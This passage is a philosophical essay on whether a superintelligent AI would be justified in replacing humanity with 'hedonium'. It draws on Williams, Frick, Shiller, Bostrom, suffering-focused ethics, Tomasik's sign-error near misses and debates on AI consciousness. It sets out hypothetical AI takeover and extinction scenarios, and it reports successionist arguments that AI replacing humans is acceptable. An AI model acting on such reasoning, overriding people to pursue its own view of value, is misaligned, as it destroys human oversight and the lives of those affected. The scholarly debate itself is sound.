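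A better defence restricts what can count towards the threshold. When people allow the killing of one person to save a city, they are thinking of victims who will die if nobody acts. A failure to create hedonium has no victims. If only preventing harm to people who exist, or will exist anyway, can override the right to life, then no amount of the hedonium's pleasure counts towards the threshold. One can accept this restriction without a full person-affecting axiology, by believing that a universe with more happy minds is better but denying that adding them could ever justify murder.

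The restriction still leaves the AI one argument. Some people and a great many animals will suffer terribly if the world continues, and their suffering is the kind of harm that could count. Knutsson cites ratings by the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who gave caged laying hens −7 and chickens raised for meat −8 on a scale from −10 to 10. But a threshold view allows killing only when there is no less harmful way to prevent the disaster, and an AI capable of rebuilding the solar system could presumably close the farms without killing anyone.

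## The case that humanity's survival matters in itself

Suppose the AI kills nobody and makes no hedonium until humanity has died out peacefully, with fewer children in each generation. Many people would still think something terrible had happened, because no human beings would be left.

Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about extinction into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only if the process of dying out is bad, so a peaceful extinction would not be bad. On *further-loss views*, extinction is also bad because of what disappears with us. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity were gone. A hedonist can hold a further-loss view, since an empty solar system contains no pleasure, but would think hedonium more than made up for that loss. People who think humanity's survival matters in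 itself believe hedonium would not make up for the loss of humanity.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that we may favour human beings simply because they are human. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that we can do this without thinking humans are important to the universe. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. Williams finds it unsurprising that human beings matter more *to us*, since we are human.

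If Williams is right, the hedonist is wrong to ask which use of the Sun is best from no particular point of view. To correct for our biases, some utilitarians imagine an "Ideal Observer" who takes in everyone's suffering impartially. Williams thinks that taking in all the world's suffering for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. This objection is weaker against a hedonist than against someone who counts only suffering, because the hedonist's observer would also feel all the pleasure.

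Critics call the preference for one's own species *speciesism* and compare it to racism. Peter Singer thinks that whether it is wrong to kill a creature depends on its individual characteristics, such as self-awareness. Williams replies that racists, when challenged, had to invent further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence. But when we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we try to rescue them without needing to know anything else about them. He also asks why self-awareness should count if being human doesn't. If it counts because we value it, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If it counts because the world is better for containing it, we are again appealing to importance from the universe's point of view.

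The second reply is stronger than the first. A preference can be unjust even if the people who have it feel no need to defend it, and Williams admits that critics may see their lack of concern as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who objects that Williams underestimates how similar the preference is to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Savulescu also rejects Williams's *internalism*, the view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On that view, someone who doesn't care about hedonium may have no reason to let it replace humanity, however blissful it would be. Critics of internalism can reply that the bliss is a reason even for people who don't care about it.

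Williams tests his own position by imagining benevolent aliens who run peaceful societies much better than we do. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some people would resist to defend humanity, and others, probably including the utilitarians, would collaborate. He then supposes that these fair-minded, farsighted aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. The collaborators might not agree, but if they hesitated, they might be giving in to the kind of prejudice they had renounced. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

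A superintelligent AI that wanted to make hedonium would be much like these aliens, but the hedonium would not. Part of Williams's reply to the charge of speciesism is that no other animal can ask us to justify how we treat it, though he accepts that intelligent visitors could. Loyalty to humanity is therefore easier to defend against simple hedonium, which can't ask for anything, than against artificial people who could ask why being human should matter so much.

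Loyalty also has limits. A father may feed his own child before a stranger's, but he may not rob the stranger's child to do it. Refusing to create hedonium is well within these limits because it takes nothing from anyone. But the father's loyalty doesn't show that the world is better if his child survives instead of the stranger's. Similarly, loyalty to humanity gives us a reason to resist the AI, but it doesn't show that a solar system of hedonium would be worse from an impartial point of view.

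Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial in this way and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, which would leave our descendants with a possibly tragic conflict between the two. Williams would probably deny that there is a conflict, since he doesn't think impartial reasons of this kind have any authority over us.

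### Valuing what already exists

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable as an end, as a natural wonder or a great work of art might be. The right response to something with final value may be to preserve it rather than produce more of it. Someone who loves Chartres Cathedral wants it to remain standing but need not want ten thousand more cathedrals. If humanity has this kind of value, an AI that destroyed humanity couldn't make up for the loss by creating a very large number of other minds.

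This view appeals to people who think that creating happy beings is neutral, neither good nor bad in itself. Frick discusses John Broome's objection that such neutrality is "greedy", meaning that adding something neutral can stop a real loss from making things worse overall. Suppose that humanity survives in world A, dies out without a successor in world B, and dies out and leaves hedonium in world C. B is worse than A. If adding happy minds is neutral, C is neither better nor worse than B. It follows that C is worse than A only if B and C are exactly equal in value. They can't always be equal, because one version of C could contain better hedonium than another, and both versions can't be exactly as good as B. If B and C can't be ranked at all, perhaps A and C can't be ranked either. People who consider hedonium neutral may therefore be unable to say that the conversion made things worse.

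The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen says that Cohen's view and Frick's can both apply to humanity itself. Someone who loves a painting loves that particular painting, not just the amount of beauty on her wall, so she would have reason to refuse an offer to burn it and replace it with a slightly more beautiful one. On this view, an AI that replaced us because our atoms could hold more value would be treating us as mere containers for value.

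But Cohen thought that a large enough improvement could justify a replacement, and a hedonist would consider this improvement enormous. Cohen's view also favours whatever exists first. If the AI had already turned Mars into hedonium, and the hedonium had any value, his reasoning would imply that human settlers shouldn't clear it away.

People who say that nothing could make up for losing humanity may mean that the loss would remain even if the world became better overall. Cohen's view supports a claim like this. A widow who remarries may be happier than she ever was, but her second husband doesn't replace her first. It is much harder to show that the world would be worse whatever we gained, because that requires giving humanity's survival absolute priority.

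Few people seem to give humanity's survival absolute priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues. On average, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another American sample, the median participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent. That participant thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority, whereas someone who gave survival absolute priority would put it first at a lower risk.

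The philosopher Samuel Scheffler began with what humanity's survival does for people alive now. In his "doomsday scenario", you learn that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thought many of our activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem much less worthwhile. In a passage quoted in *Death and the Afterlife*, Boston Review's review of his book, he concludes that in one sense the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own, because the prospect of its imminent disappearance would do more than the prospect of our own death to undermine our ability to care about other things.

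This gives people a strong reason to dread the conversion if they know it is coming. It gives them less reason to object to an unexpected conversion, since nobody would spend years expecting doomsday. Scheffler's argument also leaves open whether our successors have to be human. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could give our lives more meaning by providing a "collective afterlife", human-like lives that continue after we die. A mathematician could leave an unfinished proof to an artificial student, but not to simple hedonium, which could not continue the work.

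### Better successors than hedonium

Turning the solar system into hedonium would destroy humanity and also leave no friendship, art or inquiry, so someone who objects to it may not know which loss is bothering her. To find out, she can imagine that the AI still destroys humanity but fills the solar system with artificial minds that love one another, write novels and study physics.

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, thinks we ought to welcome successors like these. He assumes that we will be able to create minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, without our diseases and cruelty. He then argues roughly as follows:

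1. When a modest sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
2. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.
3. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.
4. So once we can create such creatures, we should let them replace us.

Shiller defends the first premise by comparing it to a principle most people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves if doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us. The non-identity problem arises for this principle too, but few people think it excuses ruining the climate for profit. He argues that it is hard to justify a duty to avoid making the future worse if there is no similar duty to make it better.

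He does not propose killing anyone or forcing humanity to die out. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty or only the "good and decent thing" to do.

One objection is that human life is valuable partly because we have to overcome our limitations. Shiller replies that we could give artificial creatures whatever limitations would be good for them, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones. Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. He thinks that creating new creatures would be easier, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. A third objection is that humanity is valuable for its contribution to diversity. He replies that artificial minds could be far more varied than we are. But he concedes that filling the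 Earth with identical creatures would lose something valuable, however good their lives were, so his argument does not support simple hedonium.

The table compares three futures that follow the same peaceful human extinction. In the first, the AI makes hedonium. In the second, it makes minds that have friendship, art and inquiry but know nothing about us. In the third, it makes minds that have all of these and also carry on our languages, sciences and unfinished work.

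| What someone values | Hedonium | Minds that know nothing about us | Minds that carry on our traditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | Best use of the Sun | Wastes energy | Wastes energy |
| Knowledge, friendship and art, whoever has them | Poor use of the Sun | Very good | Very good |
| Human traditions and projects | Great loss | Great loss | Little loss |
| Human beings themselves | Great loss | Great loss | Great loss |

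Pluralists who don't mind who has the goods on their list change their verdict once minds like ours replace the hedonium. Someone moved by Scheffler's argument may change theirs only if those minds also inherit something from us. People who agree with Williams need not change their verdict, though they may think the last future is less bleak than the first. Frick's position depends on what "humanity" means. He asks what would count as its survival but gives no positive answer. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on that question, suggests that most people don't equate humanity with all the humans now living and seem to treat it more like a corporate body. If so, perhaps artificial members could keep it going.

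Shiller is sceptical about the last row. He asks what valuable thing we have that artificial minds could not have. The only answer he finds is that we are natural, and he thinks it would be ad hoc to make that so important. But Cohen's argument does not depend on finding such a feature. The owner of a painting may prefer the original to a perfect copy, even though the copy has every feature that makes the painting beautiful. Scheffler's argument also casts doubt on Shiller's claim that we would lose little by going extinct. If many of our projects depend on humanity's future, we could lose a great deal by agreeing to end it, even if everyone is comfortable.

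Shiller thinks this attachment resembles the biases that lead people to favour their own sex or race. His comparison is stronger for artificial people than for hedonium, because artificial people could understand that we were refusing to create more of them just because they weren't human. But attachment is not always prejudice. Parents told they could have had a happier child do not usually wish for a different one, and few people would call that a bias they should overcome.

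### Is it arrogant to insist on humanity?

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) gives another reason to doubt that humanity's preferences should decide the matter. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. If the universe is infinite, for example, it probably contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. The host may have norms, and Bostrom argues that we would have reason to follow them and to build a superintelligence that does the same.

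Bostrom's reasons are partly prudential, since the host may affect what happens to us, and partly moral. If you share a sleeping compartment with several people who want the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. The host presumably knows more than we do about nearly everything, and that may include ethics. Bostrom compares caring only about humans and other life on Earth to personal selfishness. He compares insisting that our own norms must prevail no matter what to the arrogance of someone who thinks his convictions entitle him to ignore everyone else's rules. He suggests that our attitude might be even worse because we are so inferior to the host.

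Bostrom does not argue that humanity should die out, and his advice counts against the AI in the central case at least as much as against us. An AI that kills everyone because it is sure that pleasure is the only good ignores the others it shares the world with. Bostrom's "good cosmic citizen" is modest and cooperative, and he warns that a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong. Such a citizen may also be allowed to use some resources for idiosyncratic purposes, which could include keeping its species alive.

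Humanity's survival is harder to defend if the host really does want us gone. Williams would say we still have to decide which side we are on, because the host is another party with its own point of view. Bostrom's reply would depend on why the host deserves deference. If it understands ethics better than we do, its opinion is evidence that we are wrong. If it is only more powerful, we have reason to be careful, but obeying it would not make our disappearance any less of a loss.

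### The argument over AI successors

Some people in the AI industry now argue openly about whether AI should replace humanity. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, discussed "Succession to AI" in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary that opposes such views, quotes Sutton as saying that succession is inevitable and that we should not resist it. When asked about AI causing human extinction, he said "I think it would be OK" if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Williams would reject that condition because he denies that a universe can be better or worse except from some point of view.

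Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* separates people who hope for posthuman successors from pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want there to be no more creatures like us. AI Frontiers distinguishes two groups of "successionists": utilitarians, who want more well-being, and accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist, has said that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay attached to the human form forever. A hedonistic utilitarian should want hedonium, but an accelerationist should object to it if it is simple and unintelligent.

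The researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, reported by an opponent of both groups, so they are weak evidence of how common the views are. AI Frontiers also lists people at AI companies with ties to effective altruism, a movement it describes as aligned with utilitarianism. It says that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction, but raises the concern that they might risk it for a vast amount of well-being.

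As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends *Eigenism*, which gives more weight to the well-being of people with whom one is more closely connected. This is close to Williams's loyalty, but it allows degrees. By the earlier estimate, a hedonist should think that a solar system of hedonium is at least 10^15 times better than a future of ten billion biological humans. An Eigenist who gives hedonium some weight, measures well-being in the same way and adds up the weighted totals can prefer the humans only if she gives hedonium less than a 10^15th of the weight she gives them. She could instead limit how much distantly connected beings can count in total, but then the limit would protect humanity, with little help from the weights.

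AI Frontiers also objects that it would be undemocratic for a small group to gamble with humanity's future based on a moral theory most of the public rejects. This objection concerns how the decision would be made, so it would apply even if the theory were correct.

### How people judge extinction

In the first study in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78 per cent of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. The researchers then tested whether people think it would be *uniquely* bad, using a comparison adapted from Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order from best to worst then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The first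 difference is greater if the deaths matter most, but the second is greater if losing humanity's whole future matters more, and in that case extinction is uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

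| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44 | 35 | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – |
| Survivors go on to a long and extremely good future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

All the differences from the first version were statistically significant except the American result for infertility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the distant future. This fits the results for zebras and infertility, which involve fewer human deaths. The zebra result also suggests that many people care about a species continuing as well as about its members, at least when sympathy for the victims doesn't distract them.

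The last version had the largest effect. Participants were told that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, in a future "better than today in every conceivable way". Many evidently thought that extinction is worse when it prevents a better future. Someone who values humanity for the good lives it makes possible would think so too, and might accept equally good lives for artificial minds instead. But participants were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so some may have been responding to the loss of human traditions.

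Coleman and colleagues found similar attitudes in the United States and China. In three samples, between 66 and 70 per cent of people said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering, which suggests that people object to more than the deaths. However, the researchers did not ask about the possibility that artificial successors would preserve human progress.

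The closest evidence about AI is a survey cited in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), in which 71 per cent of Americans said that sentient AIs should be treated with respect and 85 per cent said that AIs should remain subservient to humans. If the same people answered both questions, at least 56 per cent held both opinions. So most people would probably resist an AI that tried to take over the solar system, even if they thought its feelings mattered. The survey doesn't show what they would think of artificial minds that inherited the solar system after humanity died out peacefully.

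## The view that relieving suffering comes first

Turning the solar system into hedonium would end every famine, disease and factory farm. People who put relieving suffering first may think this is the best thing about the conversion and care little about the bliss that follows.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses the term *suffering-focused ethics* for any moral view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. On most such views, other things matter too. The idea is old. As Knutsson and Vinding note, the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Shantideva argued that we should "dispel the pains of all".

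### What the main versions imply

The mildest version, *weak negative utilitarianism*, counts both pleasure and pain but gives pain more weight. If an outcome contains an amount P of pleasure and an amount S of suffering, its value is

P − kS,

where k is the exchange rate, the number of units of pleasure needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Classical utilitarians set k at 1.

A high exchange rate k makes conversion into painless hedonium look better, because k multiplies the suffering that would stop. Someone who sets k at 100 still counts all of the pleasure, and gives ending the suffering a hundred times the weight she would give it if k were 1. She would side with the hedonist unless the conversion itself caused a great deal of pain.

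On a stricter version of this view, no amount of pleasure can make up for the worst suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks readers whether they would rather die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect experience machine. Anyone who would choose to die thinks that, at least in her own case, the bliss would not make up for the torture. Someone who believes this about everyone can still count pleasure as good, but only to choose between outcomes with equal amounts of extreme suffering. She should rank both painless hedonium and a lifeless solar system above a human future in which anyone suffers that badly.

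Some people would accept the torture for the sake of the bliss, but that doesn't settle what they should think when the torture and the bliss belong to separate minds. Suppose you walk barefoot over hot sand because you want to swim, and the swim is worth the pain. Now suppose you control a computer that can run "hot-sand moments" on 10 per cent of its hardware and "ocean-swimming moments" on the rest, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less obvious that you should run this program, since nobody who burns her feet gets to swim. Hedonium with some pain in it would be like this program. The program produces nine times as much swimming as burning, so if the moments are equally intense, anyone with an exchange rate above 9 should refuse to run it.

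In the most radical version, called *tranquilism*, pleasure has no value beyond the relief it brings. Tranquilists think that we seek pleasure because we crave it, and that craving is a form of suffering. A mind without cravings therefore lacks nothing, whether it is ecstatic or calm. Epicurus and many Buddhists held similar views. For a tranquilist, a solar system of hedonium is no better than one of bare rock. She can welcome the end of suffering on Earth, but she has no reason to want the AI to make anything afterwards.

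The Center on Long-Term Risk supports this view with the example of 1,000 monks meditating in perfect contentment. Their temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. You can't save them, but you can release a gas that would make them euphoric until then. Releasing it seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas nobody would feel so little concern about turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into agony. A hedonist can reply that perfect contentment is already very pleasant. The example would then show only that extra pleasure matters less to people who are already happy, not that pleasure is worthless.

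### Whether anything could outweigh torture

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that two plausible claims lead to the strict view that some suffering is beyond compensation:

1. Some number of people living in torment would be worse than any number of people whose lives are almost, but not quite, worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if they only just fall short.

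The argument also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice don't change the rankings. Suppose one tormented life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones. Then two tormented lives would be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, and so on for any number of tormented lives, which contradicts claim 1. So one tormented life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By claim 2, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh all the bliss in the hedonium, so one tormented life would too.

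Mogensen does not claim we should accept this conclusion. Hedonists who add up pleasure and pain will reject claim 1, because they think enough slightly bad lives are worse than any given amount of torment.

*Against Negative Utilitarianism* objects that suffering comes in degrees. If we gradually cool scalding water, the pain of touching it shrinks to a slight inconvenience. On the strict view, a tiny drop in temperature must at some point turn a pain that nothing can outweigh into one that can be outweighed. Simon Knutsson replies that extra happiness may add less and less value. Suppose all the happiness there could ever be is worth less than 1,000. A torture worth −1,001 would then outweigh it, without any sudden jump in how bad the pain is. But if pains add up without limit, 1,001 pinpricks worth −1 each would also outweigh all possible happiness, which is much harder to believe.

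People sometimes defend the strict view with Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Some citizens walk away when they find out. Mogensen suspects that readers sympathise with them because it is wrong to use the child for other people's benefit. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country, and that saving her would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer has the same reaction. A tormented mind that the AI made by accident would be more like this distant child, because nobody's bliss would depend on its pain.

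### Why they may still oppose the conversion

Mogensen points out that the strict view is only an axiology, a view about which outcomes are better, so someone who holds it can still believe that killing people to get rid of tormented lives is wrong. This also helps with the world destruction argument, the objection that negative utilitarianism requires killing everyone. But it doesn't help someone who thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome.

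Suffering could also end without anyone dying. Sotala and Gloor mention David Pearce's proposal for minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving between better and worse states without suffering. A tranquilist should think that a human population like this is as good as hedonium. She would prefer hedonium only if it were a quicker or more certain way to end suffering.

Another reason for restraint is that people with different values usually do better by compromising. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, describes two factions that could each achieve 80 per cent of their aims through a deal, but might achieve far less by competing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares compromise with a winner-takes-all fight, in which a side with an even chance of winning can expect only 50 per cent of what it wants. For instance, people who want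 to go on living could agree to abolish factory farming, and in return people who want to end suffering could agree to leave them alive. Vinding adds that hatred and conflict may be among the main causes of the worst future suffering, so a threat to convert everyone into hedonium could itself be dangerous.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* observes that in most conflicts the parties meet again, and that people you betray this year may retaliate next year. Like the utilitarian's practical reasons against killing, this matters more for the people building an AI than for an AI already in control.

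Suffering reducers would also lose something by compromising. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that an AI faithful to our present values could still preserve our neglect of suffering, perhaps permanently. Someone who expects that future would give up a great deal by sparing humanity without firm guarantees in return.

### Errors that turn pleasure into pain

An AI trying to make hedonium could accidentally create an enormous amount of suffering. On his website, Reducing Suffering, the researcher Brian Tomasik describes "near misses", in which an AI's goals are almost right and the result is worse than if they had been completely wrong.

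Tomasik's simplest example is a sign error. Suppose an AI is meant to maximise V, the value of the world, but a fault makes it maximise −V. If V is pleasure minus pain, the AI fills the solar system with dolorium, matter that produces as much pain as possible. An AI that maximised paperclips would do much less harm. Tomasik compares this to an email from the 2016 American presidential campaign, in which an aide called a fraudulent message "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". Leaving out two letters made the reply more dangerous than gibberish would have been.

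Programmers could guard against this with error-correcting memory or by having independent teams specify the goal. They could also leave pain out of the goal. If an AI that maximises only pleasure has a sign error, it will try to eliminate pleasure, but it will have no reason to create pain. When it works correctly, however, it will also have no reason to avoid methods that cause suffering.

Even an AI that does care might cause suffering to save time. Sotala and Gloor argue that a utilitarian AI could build workers that feel pain if designing painless ones would take longer. By the hedonist's earlier figures, one second of delay would lose about two million times as much pleasure as all eight billion deaths, so an AI that reasoned this way could accept a lot of suffering to start a second sooner.

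Tomasik thinks a less extreme mistake is slightly more realistic. An AI asked to create as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand what makes a mind happy and create minds with depression or schizophrenia. These minds would probably suffer far less than the same amount of dolorium, since the AI would not be trying to hurt them, but they could fill the solar system.

### Whether pain is as cheap as pleasure

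How much harm a mistake would do depends partly on how much pain a joule can produce. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman expects dolorium to produce as many units of pain per joule as hedonium produces units of pleasure. If pleasure requires memory or conscious reflection, pain presumably does too, so neither should need more hardware than the other.

In human experience, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, which Shulman explains by evolution. An animal loses all its future offspring if it is fatally injured but gains a few at most from a single sexual encounter, so animals have more reason to feel intense pain than intense pleasure. Hedonium doesn't have to survive or reproduce, and its designer can set pleasure to the maximum. Shulman concludes that the future looks good to a classical hedonist if it will contain even moderately more hedonium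 than dolorium.

A commenter on the post objected that pleasure might still require more energy than pain, because far more arrangements of matter are deadly than healthy, and orderly arrangements take more energy to maintain. A reply in the thread said that evolution linked pain to damage and pleasure to good functioning, and that artificial minds need not have these links.

Knutsson (2017), in a reply on his website, objects that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He asks whether we could produce more "fearons" or more "pridons" per joule, using imagined units of fear and pride. Without a definition, the question has no clear answer. One could define a unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine designed to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might not seem to suffer much.

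This objection shows that Shulman has not established that H equals D, though it gives no reason to think that D is larger. He appeals to the choices people and animals make, but he also thinks evolution distorted their experience. The objection is also a problem for weak negative utilitarians, because an exchange rate of 100 means nothing unless a unit of pain is the same size as a unit of pleasure.

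Knutsson also points out that energy efficiency differs from intensity, so pain could become much more intense than pleasure even if H and D were equal. Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware. If an AI ran hedonium for billions of years, those resources might hardly affect the total. But a machine that is easier to build may also be easier to build by accident.

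Shulman proposed distinguishing classical utilitarians from those who give pain more weight by asking how much hedonium each would require in exchange for accepting some dolorium. Knutsson replies that the answers could reflect two different disagreements. Someone who refuses a trade might think pain matters more than pleasure, or might think dolorium produces more pain per joule than hedonium produces pleasure. It is clearer to ask how much weight each person gives to equal amounts of pleasure and pain.

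The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* grants that evolution probably made avoiding disaster more urgent than seizing opportunities, but denies that this shows anything about what pleasure is worth. Perhaps animals seek food and sex to relieve a need. If so, complete contentment may be the best possible state, and no pleasure could be the opposite of torture. Even if bliss could be as intense as torture, it would not necessarily make up for it, because a mind in agony has a problem that needs solving, while no one misses out if a blissful mind is never created.

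Shulman suspects that people who had experienced both extreme pleasure and extreme pain would give less extra weight to pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that we haven't come close to experiencing the worst suffering either, and that some people who have known intense bliss still think pleasure can't outweigh pain. It adds that evolution gave us a strong desire to keep living, which may bias us towards thinking that happiness makes up for life's pains.

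I think the reply works against anyone who infers equal value directly from equal intensity, but it doesn't show that pleasure is worthless. A few people who examine their experience report finding nothing better than calm, but Rawlette examines hers and finds that pleasure is good in itself. The biases also point in both directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

### How much dolorium cancels the hedonium

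Suppose an AI uses a share x of the Sun's output for dolorium by accident and the rest for hedonium. The result is no better than an empty solar system when

(1 − x)H = kxD, so x = 1/(1 + kD/H).

The table gives this break-even share for three exchange rates, first assuming, as Shulman does, that H and D are equal, and then assuming that pain takes a tenth of the resources to produce that an equal amount of pleasure does.

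| Exchange rate (k) | Pain and pleasure equally cheap | Pain ten times as cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Infinite | Any amount | Any amount |

If the exchange rate is 100 and pain takes the same resources to produce as pleasure, the AI could ruin the whole project by getting 1 per cent of it wrong. If the rate is infinite, one tormented mind running on 20 watts, about 5 × 10^-26 of the Sun's output, would be enough to ruin it. An exchange rate of 10 gives the same 1 per cent if pain takes a tenth of the resources that pleasure does, which is why Knutsson thinks trade-offs are a poor way to tell people's values apart.

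The same figures apply to the risk of a sign error. If the AI will make either only hedonium or only dolorium, someone with an exchange rate of 100 should prefer an empty solar system once the chance of dolorium exceeds about 1 per cent. A classical utilitarian should accept any chance below 50 per cent.

The last row needs a qualification for people who think that only extreme suffering is beyond compensation. If the most efficient dolorium were a vast number of mildly uncomfortable minds, perhaps none of them would suffer extremely, and the hedonium could outweigh their combined discomfort.

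These figures also compare the result with an empty solar system, but the alternative to the conversion is a world in which people and animals continue to suffer. Someone with an infinite exchange rate should still prefer hedonium with one tormented mind to a human future with two equally tormented ones. Leaving humanity alone also risks torment, so she has to ask which choice is likely to lead to less of it.

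## Whether the machinery would feel anything

An AI that set out to make hedonium could also fail by building hardware that feels nothing. A hedonist would then count all future human pleasure as lost and nothing as gained. Pluralists would also count the loss of friendship, knowledge and art, with no bliss to offset it. People who think a large enough benefit can override the right to life would find no benefit here, and those who think nothing can override it would object whether or not the hardware felt anything. All of them should call the result a catastrophe, as bad as Bostrom's example of a machine that takes the solar system apart to solve a mathematical problem. The exceptions are people who would prefer an empty solar system to a human future, such as a tranquilist who expects that future to contain suffering, because hardware that feels nothing wouldn't suffer.

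A hedonist would value hedonium only if it were conscious and its experience were pleasant. A thing is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that thing. A machine that experienced only an unchanging field of white would be conscious, but it would have no value to a hedonist.

### Computation or life

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes it as mainstream in the philosophy of mind but not the consensus. Shulman relied on something like it in his first sketch of hedonium, since he expected efficient hardware to emulate nervous systems and have the same feelings.

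The best-known argument that silicon could have experiences is a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the cells did, so her behavior doesn't change. A single replacement seems unlikely to change what she feels. If none of them does, she ends up with a silicon brain and all her old experiences. Otherwise, her experience fades while she still describes the taste of her coffee as warmly as before.

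The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) gives two replies in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. First, following the philosopher Ned Block, he says the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on what brains are made of, her experience does change, and she might not notice. Second, he says the silicon parts may be impossible to make. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, which diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Seth thinks these facts make functionalism less safe to assume, but he doesn't claim they refute it.

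He adds that simulating a thing usually doesn't produce it. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. The LessWrong discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the counterexample of a simulated calculator, which really does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation produces a real computation, so the weather analogy helps only if we already know whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition.

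Seth's own view is *biological naturalism*, on which only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Unlike computers, cells continually rebuild themselves. He thinks emotional experiences feel good or bad because they are part of the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which help keep the body alive. If so, hardware with no body to regulate would lack the process that pleasure grew out of. His case rests on how well this explains human experience, and it doesn't show that no other process could produce such feelings. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the related point that the physical difference between a simulated metabolism and a real one doesn't by itself show that consciousness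 needs biology.

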